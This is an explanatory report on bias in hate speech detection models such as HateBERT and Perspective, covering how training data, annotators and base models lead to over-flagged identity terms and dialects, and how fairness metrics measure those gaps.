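# Bias in hate speech detection models: HateBERT, over-flagged identity terms and the evidence on debiasing

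## What does a hate speech classifier do, and what does it mean to call one biased?

A hate speech classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be hateful and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Social media companies use classifiers because human moderators cannot read every post, and social scientists use them to estimate how much hate circulates on a site. Research on the task began in the early 2010s, according to Yin and Zubiaga's *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021). By 2020 the usual method was to adapt BERT, a general-purpose language model from Google, using tens of thousands of labelled posts. Wang and Song's *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that platforms and researchers increasingly prompt large language models for the same task.

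A hate speech classifier is biased if its mistakes affect some social groups more than others and the meaning of the posts doesn't explain the difference. The term covers several distinct faults, which harm different people. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the classifier reaches a decision.

### From labelled posts to a decision

Building a hate speech classifier starts with human judgements. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) took a list of terms that internet users had reported as hateful, searched Twitter for them, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets. Paid online workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. At least three workers judged each tweet, and the majority vote decided its label. Every tweet in the sample contained a term from the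 list, yet the workers labelled only 5% as hate speech and 76% as offensive but not hateful. The tweets became one of the field's standard training sets, and a classifier trained on them learns what to treat as hate from those workers' votes.

A classifier could learn from the labelled posts alone, but 25,000 tweets are not much text for learning English, so researchers use pre-trained models. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words are usually a single token, while rare words are split into several. The network represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and adjusts it layer by layer based on the tokens on both sides. "Black" therefore gets a different vector in a sentence about coffee than in one about voters.

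BERT acquired this ability by learning to fill gaps in text. Its developers took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals from the surrounding text, which required no human labelling. A network that does this well has learned a good deal about grammar and about which words tend to appear together.

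Fine-tuning means training this network further on labelled examples of one task. BERT places a special marker in front of every text, and after the last layer the marker's vector, C, serves as a summary of the whole. Fine-tuning adds a single output layer, a small table of weights W, which turns C into one number per label; a standard function, softmax, then converts those numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

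p = softmax(CWᵀ)

In the smaller version of BERT, the vector C holds 768 numbers, so classifying text as "hateful" or "not hateful" requires only 1,536 new weights. But training also changes all 110 million existing weights, so an unwanted response to a word such as "Muslim" may not be stored in any one place where an engineer could find and delete it.

The classifier outputs a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a post is flagged. A common default is 50%, which has no special justification. A company that deletes flagged posts automatically has reason to set the threshold high, while one that sends them to moderators can set it lower. Some researchers avoid the choice by using AUC, which measures only how well the scores rank hateful posts above harmless ones. *HateBERT* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a BERT further trained on posts from banned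 Reddit communities, says that people should always supervise such tools because the training data lack the context in which a message appeared.

### Hate, abuse, offence and toxicity

There is no agreed definition of hate speech for a classifier to learn. *Hate Speech* (Barnes, 2022), an encyclopedia entry on the philosophy of the subject, reports four ways the legal scholar Robert Post thinks one could define the term: by the harm the speech does, the kind of words it uses, the ideas it conveys, or its offence against dignity. Post thinks the choice depends on what the definition is for.

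Dataset builders have still had to choose a definition. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses a typical one, under which hate speech is abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members because they belong to it. Abusive language is a broader category that covers hurtful language against any person or group, for example because of their looks, opinions or religion. Offensive language is broader still and includes swearing with no target. Caselli and colleagues order the three by how specific they are, from hate speech as the most specific to offensive language as the most general.

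Toxicity does not fit on that scale, because its definition depends on a comment's effect on other readers. Perspective, a widely used scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that will probably drive other users out of the conversation (quoted in Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020, *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*).

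In *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments*, Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues (2023) compared 23 papers and found that their definitions of these terms contradict one another. Fortuna's group, for instance, classes toxicity as a type of offensive speech, while a 2021 paper by Julian Risch and colleagues does the reverse.

These differences have practical consequences, as an experiment in *HateBERT* shows. Two of its datasets consist of the same 14,100 tweets, labelled once for offence and once for abuse. Of the 860 tweets held back for testing, 240 are labelled offensive and 178 abusive. A BERT trained on the offence labels and tested on the abuse labels found 69% of the abusive tweets, but only 51% of the tweets it flagged were abusive. When a BERT trained on the abuse labels was tested on the offence labels, 78% of the tweets it flagged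 were offensive, but it found only 42% of the offensive tweets. Each model was applying the label it had been trained on, while the test used the other.

Two datasets can also use the same label for different content. Fortuna and colleagues compared the average word content of six datasets and found that the "hate speech" in the 2017 tweets described above differed greatly from the "hate speech" in another well-known Twitter dataset. Yin and Zubiaga report that fine-tuned BERT models lost between 2 and 30 points, on a 100-point scale that combines correct flags and missed cases, when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) found that newer models trained on harmful language in general still transferred incompletely to misogyny, though models built specifically for safety work did considerably better.

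Some of what looks like bias is a mismatch between the label a model was trained to predict and the one it is used for. If a company uses an offence detector to find hate, the detector will flag friendly swearing, and friends who swear a lot will be right to complain. Anyone who calls a flag false first has to say which definition they are using.

### Counting the errors group by group

Once the definition is fixed, a classifier can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of non-hateful texts it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of hateful texts it misses. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 posts about each of two groups.

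| | Posts about group A | Posts about group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 180 | 45 |
| **False positive rate** | **20%** | **5%** |
| Hateful posts | 100 | 100 |
| Hateful posts missed | 10 | 40 |
| **False negative rate** | **10%** | **40%** |
| All posts judged correctly | 81% | 91.5% |

The classifier is right on 86% of all 2,000 posts, but that figure hides the differences between the groups. A harmless post about group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless post about group B, while members of group B get four times as much unflagged hate. The bottom row makes the classifier look better for group B only because harmless posts outnumber hateful ones nine to one. That imbalance also means that two thirds of the 270 flagged posts about group A are harmless.

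Moving the threshold does not fix this, because a higher one would spare group A some false flags but let through more of the hate against group B. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, make the same point about a single community. Making a classifier less sensitive so that it stops silencing speakers of a dialect also reduces those speakers' protection. They argue that both errors come from judging a message by its vocabulary instead of by what it does, and that a fix for either error should be tested for its effect on the other.

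### The faults that go by the name of bias

Much of the evidence on separate faults comes from HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short test sentences. Röttger and colleagues wrote it after interviewing 21 people at organisations that work on online hate. Many of the sentences appear in seven versions, each naming a different group. At the end of 2020 and the start of 2021, they tested four systems: a BERT fine-tuned on the 25,000 tweets from 2017, a BERT fine-tuned on a newer set of 100,000 tweets, Perspective, and SiftNinja, another commercial service. The table shows the share of cases each system got wrong.

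| | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement about a group, flagged | 79.4% | 41.3% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Reclaimed slur, flagged | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Hate quoted in order to denounce it, flagged | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Hateful statement, missed | 24.5% | 34.5% | 10.5% | 91.0% |

The sentences are deliberately difficult to classify, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary traffic. SiftNinja's perfect result in the first row is also not evidence that it can tell neutral sentences from hateful ones, because the last row shows that it hardly flags anything.

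**False flags on neutral mentions.** The first row concerns sentences such as "I live with two Muslims", where "Muslims" is an identity term, a word that names a social group and is not itself an insult. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, give two real examples containing "black". In the *New York Times*, a journalist writes that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". On the social network Gab, an anonymous user ranks Black people below every other race and says this will never change. A fine-tuned BERT flagged both as hate speech.

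The pair illustrates the fault but doesn't quite prove it, because the newspaper sentence also contains "threatening" and "hatred", and either word could have raised the score. To show that "black" raised it, one has to change only that word or estimate how much it contributed. Such flags harm anyone who discusses the group, especially its members, who can hardly describe their lives without naming it. The 2017 classifier misjudged a tweet by a gay man who was pleased to see an openly queer actor in a leading role.

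A classifier can be biased by missing more of the hate aimed at one group than at others. This harms the people targeted, who keep receiving abuse that the system would have caught had it named another group. On the HateCheck sentences that differ only in the group named, the BERT trained on 25,000 tweets classified 35% correctly when the group was women and between 69% and 74% for each of the other six. Only 96 of the 421 sentences about women are harmless, so even if the model got all of those wrong, it must have missed more than half of the hateful ones. The other BERT did worst on disabled people, with 37% correct. Perspective classified about 80% correctly for every group.

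Current models are far more accurate, but some still make more errors about some groups than others. Wang and Song tested four large language models on the same sentences in September 2026. One missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about the other groups, and for a second model the gap was 4.4 points.

Both faults are forms of identity-term bias, in which mentioning a group raises or lowers the classifier's score or error rate for no reason related to the text's meaning.

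A classifier can also wrongly flag a post because of its dialect, even if the post mentions no group. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. The classifiers tended to flag tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. This gap doesn't by itself show that more of the flags were false, since the two sets of tweets might differ in content. But other work makes it hard to attribute the gap to content alone. In a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, people who learned the likely dialect of a tweet became significantly less likely to label it offensive, so part of the problem was how outsiders read the dialect.

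*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) notes that dialect bias leads to more frequent suppression of speech by Black authors, and Black users are also among the most common targets of the hate that the classifier is meant to detect.

A reclaimed slur is an insult for a group that its members use among themselves without hostility. All four systems in the table wrongly flagged most reclaimed slurs, although each correctly judged at least 98% of the harmless sentences with ordinary swearing. Results also varied greatly by slur. The BERT trained on 25,000 tweets got every case right for one slur and every case wrong for another. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Mock insults are a friendly custom among drag queens, but the service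 scored them as hostile.

People who quote hate speech to condemn it face the same problem, even if they don't belong to the targeted group. A campaigner interviewed by Röttger and colleagues had seen moderation systems flag posts that quoted someone to criticise them. When a platform removes such a post, it removes speech that defends the people targeted. Human labellers make this mistake too. In the 2017 tweets, workers labelled a complaint about a sports team's racist name "hate speech", apparently because they had skimmed it and stopped at the name.

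In Wang and Song's 2026 tests, most of the differences in false positives between groups disappeared when the sentences were identical except for the group mentioned. The differences in the full HateCheck suite came largely from reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for some groups but not others.

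## Why do classifiers learn to treat identity terms as signs of hate?

A classifier learns to treat "gay" or "Muslim" as a sign of hate when the word and the hate label occur together more often in its training posts than in ordinary conversation. Much of this imbalance arises when researchers choose where to look for hate, before anyone labels a post. The people who label the posts then add errors, and the base model may bring further associations from its pre-training text. The evidence is strongest for the effect of where researchers look and weakest for the effect of pre-training.

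### Searching for hate

A random sample of posts contains very little hate. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries where people tweet mainly in English. Annotators labelled 0.7% of them hateful on average, and less than 2% in every language and country. At that average rate, a team would have to label about 143,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones.

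So researchers search for hateful posts instead. According to Yin and Zubiaga, every social media dataset of hateful or offensive posts up to 2021 used some method to raise the share of hate, most often a keyword search or a list of accounts known for posting it. One team searched for common slurs together with other terms about minorities. Another combined insults with neutral keywords and added the accounts of likely victims.

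A search for slurs against a group finds hostile posts about that group, many of which also contain the group's ordinary name. It misses the far more numerous posts that mention a Muslim colleague or a gay wedding, because those contain no slur. The name is therefore common among the hateful posts collected and rare among the harmless ones. Collecting posts from a hostile forum has much the same effect, since few people there mention the group kindly.

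Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined how keyword searches affect which words predict abuse. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word appears with a label than chance would predict. In a set of tweets that Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues published in 2018, which was close to a random sample, the top ten were all swear words, slurs and insults such as "idiot". In 16,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had gathered in 2016 with 17 search terms, the top three were "commentator", "comedian" and "football", with "announcer" just behind. Many of the sexist tweets in that dataset were about whether women should commentate on football.

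Wiegand's group then trained a simple classifier on the 2016 tweets and ran it on 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, but when the researchers read the tweets, they judged at most 5% to be abusive.

The same thing happens with identity terms. In an older dataset of 3,438 posts, only 14% of the posts were abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive ones. In a Facebook dataset, common Arabic personal names correlated strongly with abuse. The search can also make a word look like evidence against hate. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that a model trained on the 25,000 tweets from 2017 treated "yankees" and "bird" this way. Both words were in the dictionary of hate terms used to build that dataset, and people mostly use them harmlessly.

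The two Twitter datasets in Wiegand's comparison also differ in their annotators and definitions, so sampling may not explain the whole contrast. But annotators probably couldn't have made "football" a sign of abuse if the search hadn't first filled the dataset with quarrels about football. The near-random 2018 tweets also suggest that sampling matters for identity terms. In those tweets, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between harmless identity mentions and toxicity, compared with 0.67 for swear words.

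Ordinary testing hides the problem, because researchers usually test a classifier on posts held back from the same search. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 misleading topic words from the 2016 tweets, the classifier's score on that dataset fell from 80.5 to 74.7 out of 100. Those words had been raising its score, which they would not do on a random sample. Across the models that Tonneau and colleagues tested, average precision, which is high when a model ranks hateful posts above the rest, was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on their random tweets. Some of that drop occurs because average precision falls when hateful posts are rarer, even if the model is no worse. Tonneau and colleagues also blame a mismatch in targets, because the groups that academic datasets concentrate on are often not the ones that attract most hate on Twitter.

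### What a lopsided count does to a score

It can take little for a classifier to learn to treat an identity term as a sign of hate. Suppose a training set has 20,000 posts, and the term "Muslim" appears in 4% of the hateful ones and 0.5% of the others.

| | Hateful posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the training set | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Posts containing "Muslim" | 200 | 75 |
| Share containing "Muslim" | 4% | 0.5% |

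The likelihood ratio of a word is its share among hateful posts divided by its share among the others, here 4 / 0.5 = 8. One of the simplest text classifiers, naive Bayes, starts from the odds of hate in the training set and multiplies them by the ratio of each word in the text:

odds(hateful given the text) = odds(hateful) × ratio(word 1) × ratio(word 2) × …

The starting odds of hate are 5,000 to 15,000, or 1/3. Suppose that in the sentence "My Muslim neighbour grows tomatoes", the four words other than "Muslim" have a combined ratio of 1/2, because hateful posts rarely mention tomatoes. Without "Muslim", the odds are 1/6, a score of 14%. "Muslim" has a ratio of 8, which raises the odds to 8/6, a score of 57%. The classifier therefore flags the sentence at the usual threshold of 50%, although no other word in it counts towards hate. A term with a ratio of 8 is enough to flag any sentence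 that would otherwise score more than 11%.

Collecting posts by searching for hate inflates this score in two ways. It raises the ratio, and it raises the starting odds, since a quarter of the posts in this training set are hateful. If the classifier kept the same ratios but started from 0.7%, the share of hateful posts that Tonneau's group found on Twitter, the sentence would score under 3%.

Ratios in real datasets vary widely. The figures for "Jew" in the older dataset imply a ratio of about 24, assuming each mention came from a different post. In the near-random 2018 tweets, the correlation of 0.04 implies a ratio of roughly 1.5 for harmless identity mentions as a whole.

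BERT processes each word in context rather than multiplying ratios, so in principle it can learn that "Muslim" indicates hate only when the surrounding words are hostile. To learn that, it needs many harmless sentences containing the word. In the example, only 75 of 15,000 harmless posts have one, so treating the word itself as a sign of hate adds very little to the training loss. Lucas Dixon and colleagues gave much the same explanation in 2018 for the high toxicity scores that Perspective gave to "I am a gay man".

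A correlation in the training data doesn't prove that a fine-tuned network relies on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for this reliance. One language model proposes surface patterns that might correlate with a label, and a program checks which ones do. Another model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's score changes. Of ten patterns confirmed to correlate with labels in a dataset about logical inference, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on only six. In tests on sentiment, the researchers found no pattern that the classifier relied on.

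### Labelling the posts

A better search would not fix wrong labels. If annotators mark harmless posts as hateful, the classifier learns to do the same. The best evidence of this concerns dialect and reclaimed slurs more than neutral identity terms, and most of it comes from two 2019 studies. An October 2026 review by Sabadin and colleagues still relies on both.

Twitter doesn't record the dialect of a tweet, so both studies estimated it with a model by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues. The model learned which words are associated with each population from about 60 million geotagged tweets, which Blodgett's team had matched with census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from. It estimates how much of a new tweet's language resembles that of each group. "White-aligned" tweets use language that resembles that of white neighbourhoods.

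Sap and colleagues found that the estimated probability of African American English correlated at 0.42 with the annotators' label "offensive" in the 2017 tweets and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the 2018 tweets. They then trained a neural network on each dataset and counted its errors on tweets held back from training. The table shows how often each network applied a label that the annotators had not.

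| Training data and label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 tweets, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017 tweets, "hate speech" | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 2018 tweets, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 tweets, "hateful" | 1.7% | 0.8% |

False flags for offence or abuse were five to six times as common on tweets in African American English as on white-aligned tweets. In the 2017 dataset, however, false flags for "hate speech" were more common on white-aligned tweets, so a platform that removes only hate would see a different bias from one that removes everything offensive. The network trained on the 2018 dataset also classified as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

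All these rates depend on the annotators' labels being correct. If annotators labelled too much of the dialect as offensive, some of the flags counted as correct here were also false, and the true rate is higher than 46%.

To find out whether annotators do this, Sap's group had paid online workers judge 1,351 tweets from the two datasets under three conditions, with five judgements per tweet in each. One set of workers saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet with a note on the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, workers who saw only the text answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. That fell to 33.1% with the dialect shown and 30.1% with the race shown. Workers who saw the likely race were also less likely to find the tweets offensive themselves, answering "yes" 18.0% of the time, compared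 with 26.9% for those who saw only the text. The smaller fall with the dialect shown was not statistically significant.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of knowing the dialect. The extra instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples from African American English. Some workers may have just followed that hint. Sap and colleagues mention that workers may also have answered to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three quarters of the workers were white.

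Annotators' own beliefs also affect the labels. In a later study by Sap's group, which Sabadin and colleagues summarise, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would make both errors.

In 2019, Davidson and colleagues tested whether the problem was limited to one set of annotators by training a simple word-counting classifier on each of five datasets. They ran the classifiers on tweets by users who mostly wrote in one dialect, 1.1 million in African American English and 14.5 million in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the 2017 tweets labelled 4.9% of the first group and 1.9% of the second as hate speech. The one trained on the 2018 tweets labelled 11.1% and 6.1%. Feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled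 one of the five datasets, but the classifier trained on it still called tweets in African American English sexist almost twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English.

The millions of test tweets were unlabelled, so these are flag rates, not false positive rates, and differences in vocabulary could account for some of the gap. One reclaimed slur appeared in about 2.25% of the tweets in African American English and 0.15% of the others. But that word can explain only part of the gap, because even without the tweets that contain it, the 2017 classifier labels tweets in African American English as hate speech about twice as often as the others.

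Comparing only tweets that contain the same word gave mixed results. Among tweets with the reclaimed slur, the 2017 classifier labelled 57.8% of those in African American English and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech, reversing the gap. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the 2018 tweets labelled 7.4% of those in African American English and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech, a wider gap than before.

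Davidson's group attributes some of this to how the posts were found. A few of the dictionary's search terms were especially common in African American English, so the 2017 tweets contain a lot of the dialect, much of it in posts with words that annotators labelled offensive. The search and the labels together strengthen the link between the dialect and the offensive label.

### Is inferred dialect a fair stand-in for race?

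These studies measure bias against a dialect, which may be a weak guide to bias against Black authors. Many African Americans don't write in the dialect on Twitter, and some people who do are not African American. Sap and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.21 between the dialect model's estimate and authors' self-reported race. The measure may also be partly circular, as Davidson and colleagues concede. If the model identifies the dialect by some of the same words that annotators call offensive, its estimates will correlate with the annotators' labels whatever they think of the dialect.

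Sap's group recomputed the correlations in the two datasets, each time leaving out the tweets that contained a particular word. Nearly all of the correlations held up. The exception was the label "hateful" in the 2018 tweets, where leaving out tweets with one reclaimed slur cut the correlation from 0.14 to 0.05.

They also ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the 2017 tweets gave tweets by African American authors an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, against 13.5% for white authors. Grouping tweets by inferred dialect instead gave averages of 38.7% and 18.5%. The ratio was about 2 for inferred dialect and 1.5 for stated race, which suggests that using dialect as a proxy overstates the difference by race but doesn't account for all of it. Both comparisons assume that the groups write equally offensive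 tweets on average, and Yin and Zubiaga warn that this may not be true.

The distinction matters for debiasing. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* tested a method that cut false flags on the dialect from 16.8% to 13.7% but barely changed the gap between writers who stated different races.

### What the base model brings

Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on billions of words, some of them hostile. If that base model links a group with insults, the classifier might keep the link even when the fine-tuning posts are well chosen. This is a greater concern for HateBERT, whose extra pre-training text came from banned Reddit communities.

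Elsafoury (2023), in *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models*, tested the idea on the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The test uses 1,638 pairs of short sentences. Both sentences in a pair name the same group, but one has an insulting word where the other has a friendly one, as in "You are a dumb …" and "You are a friendly …". For each sentence, the score adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the words the two versions share:

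score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | M)

Here uᵢ are the shared words and M is the insulting or friendly word. A model's bias is the share of pairs in which the insulting version scores higher, so 0.5 means no preference.

BERT scored higher for marginalised racial groups (0.58) than for other racial groups (0.50). It scored slightly lower for women than for men, and lower for groups marginalised by sexual orientation (0.58) than for others (0.71). It scored 0.68 for disabled people, who had no comparison group. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the measure is an uncertain starting point.

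Elsafoury then compared these scores with the unfairness of classifiers built from the same three models and trained on Civil Comments, a large collection of reader comments from news sites. The study measured unfairness as the gap between marginalised and other groups in false positive rate, in the share of hateful posts caught, or in AUC. Classifiers built from more biased models tended to have larger gaps in false positive rate and AUC, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. Pooling the nine combinations of model and attribute in the published tables gives a correlation of about 0.6 for false positives, 0.8 for AUC and almost zero for the share of hate caught.

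Those pooled figures make the measure look better than it is, because they mix differences between attributes with differences between models. A developer choosing a base model needs to know which one will give the fairest classifier, and the results conflict on that question. RoBERTa had the highest bias score for women but produced the smallest gap in false positives between women and men, 0.4 percentage points. It also had the highest score for marginalised religions, where it produced the largest gap, 2.1 points. Older tests of social bias were no more consistent. CrowS-Pairs scores rose with unfairness in the classifiers, while SEAT scores fell. With only three base models, the study can't rule out an effect of pre-training, but it gives little reason to expect that a low bias score before fine-tuning will lead to a fair classifier afterwards.

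## How is the bias measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers compare a classifier's error rates between groups, check how well its scores rank posts about each group, or swap the group named in a sentence and see how much the score changes. These measures often disagree, and a change to a classifier can improve one while making another worse. They disagree mostly because they measure different things, though some of the disagreement is noise from small test sets.

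### Gaps in error rates

The simplest approach is to compare false positive rates. Lucas Dixon and colleagues, who introduced the template test in 2018, added up the gaps over a whole list of identity terms. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) gives their formula for the false positive equality difference:

FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here FPR is the false positive rate on the whole test set, and FPRₜ is the rate on texts containing term t. A second sum, FNED, does the same with false negative rates. Each sum is zero if every term has the same rate as the whole test set.

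Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, use a close relative, the disparity sum, which measures each group against the average of the groups' rates:

Disp = Σ_g |rate_g − average rate|

The rate can be false positives, false negatives or accuracy. With two groups, the sum is simply the difference between them.

FPED and FNED are sums, so they grow with the number of groups. If every group's false positive rate is 2 percentage points away from the overall rate, FPED is 14 points for seven groups and 100 points for the fifty terms in Dixon's test. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) argue that researchers should correct for the number of groups so that results can be compared across studies. They note that many papers rely on FPED and FNED alone. They also want researchers to publish the result for each group, because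 a total or an average can hide one badly treated group among many. Ratios can also mislead, since false positive rates of 0.2% and 0.1% differ by a factor of two but by only one post in a thousand.

Small test sets also make an unbiased classifier look slightly biased. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags exactly 10% of harmless posts about each of two groups, and a researcher tests it on 200 such posts per group. By chance alone, the two measured rates will differ by about 2.4 points on average. The formulas ignore the direction of a gap, so these chance differences don't cancel out. Such noise may explain why Wang and colleagues did no better than chance when they used models' group gaps on a validation set to predict which models would have the smallest gaps on the test set.

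All of these measures also depend on the threshold. A classifier may treat two groups equally at 50% and very unequally at 70%.

### Measures that need no threshold

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means that some threshold separates hateful from harmless texts perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A single AUC for the whole test set can't show which identity terms cause the errors, so *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) calculates it on selected parts of the data. The paper divides the texts into those that mention a given group and the rest, called the background.

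| Measure | Harmless texts | Hateful texts | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The classifier confuses hate and harmless talk about the group |
| BPSN AUC | Mention the group | Background | Harmless mentions score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC | Background | Mention the group | Hate against the group scores too low, so false negatives are likely |

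BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive", where positive means hateful. BPSN comes closest to measuring the fault this report began with, false flags on neutral mentions of identity terms.

Borkan's group at Jigsaw tried the measures on two versions of Perspective's toxicity model, using 77,000 template sentences with 50 identity terms. In the first version, the BPSN AUC was 0.57 for "gay" and 0.43 for "homosexual". A value below 0.5 means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. The subgroup AUC, which compares only sentences containing the same term, was 0.98 for both terms. The model ranked the toxic sentences in each group above the harmless ones almost perfectly, so a test restricted to those sentences would have found little wrong.

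An earlier measure, pinned AUC, tried to capture all this in one number. It mixes equal numbers of texts from the group and from the full test set, then calculates a single AUC. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, explain why they abandoned it. Writing D for the full test set, g for the group, and − and + for harmless and toxic texts, they show that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four others:

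pinned AUC = w₁·AUC(D⁻, D⁺) + w₂·AUC(g⁻, g⁺) + w₃·AUC(D⁻, g⁺) + w₄·AUC(g⁻, D⁺)

Each weight is the share of harmless–toxic pairs of that kind. The last term is essentially BPSN, and it counts for less when the test set has fewer harmless texts about the group. When Borkan and colleagues randomly deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the template test, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed. BPSN doesn't have this weakness because it always compares harmless texts about the group with toxic texts from the background, however many there are of each.

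This matters for real comments, where the share of toxic ones varies by group. Along with the new measures, Borkan's group released the Civil Comments data, about 1.8 million reader comments that crowd workers labelled for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, workers also marked which groups the comment referred to, so they could identify references that a word list would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god". Overall, 8.0% of the comments were toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mentioned women and 28.4% of those that mentioned gay people.

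The AUC measures have a blind spot of their own. They register a difference between groups only if it puts a harmless text above a hateful one. In one of Borkan's simulations, the scores for a group are all somewhat too high, but not high enough to cause such mistakes, and the BPSN AUC is 0.99. To detect shifts like this, the researchers added the average equality gap:

AEG = ½ − P(background text scores higher than group text)

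The AEG is calculated separately for harmless and toxic texts. It is 0 if neither the group's texts nor the other texts tend to score higher, and 0.5 if the group's texts always do. In the simulation it was 0.42. The AEG measures how consistently one set of texts scores higher but not by how much, so a tiny but consistent difference can push it to the maximum. Between the two versions of Perspective, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" rose from 0.43 to 0.91, while the AEG for harmless sentences fell only from 0.50 to 0.45.

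With three AUCs per group, researchers usually want a summary. Some simply average over identity terms, as *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) does. *HateXplain* (2020), which introduced a dataset with human explanations for its labels, uses a power mean over the N groups instead:

M = ( (1/N) Σ mₛᵖ )^(1/p)

Here mₛ is the AUC for group s. A negative p pulls the result towards the lowest AUC. For three groups with AUCs of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.83, while the power mean with p = −5 is 0.72. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), for instance, still uses these summaries.

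### Swapping the group

Comments about different groups also differ in topic and tone, so counterfactual measures change only the identity term. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a toxicity model that gave "Some people are gay" a score of 98% and "Some people are straight" a score of 2%. Their measure, the counterfactual token fairness gap, is the average change in score over all the swapped versions x′ of a text x:

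gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here f is the classifier's score. The researchers then average the gap over every text that contains an identity term.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which compares the original score with the average of the swapped scores:

IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′)|

The two formulas agree if there is only one group to swap in. With more groups, differences can cancel out in the later measure. If a comment about Muslims scores 0.5, its Christian version 0.3 and its Jewish version 0.7, Garg's gap is 0.2 and the later measure is 0.

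Neither formula shows which group the classifier treats worse. To find the direction of the bias, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, took 333 HateCheck templates, each in seven versions, and subtracted the median of the seven scores from each score. All the models they tested scored sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims above the median, and sentences about women and disabled people below it. ToxDect-roberta, which its developers had trained specifically to reduce bias, had the largest bias. It scored sentences about Black people an average of 33.9 percentage points above the median.

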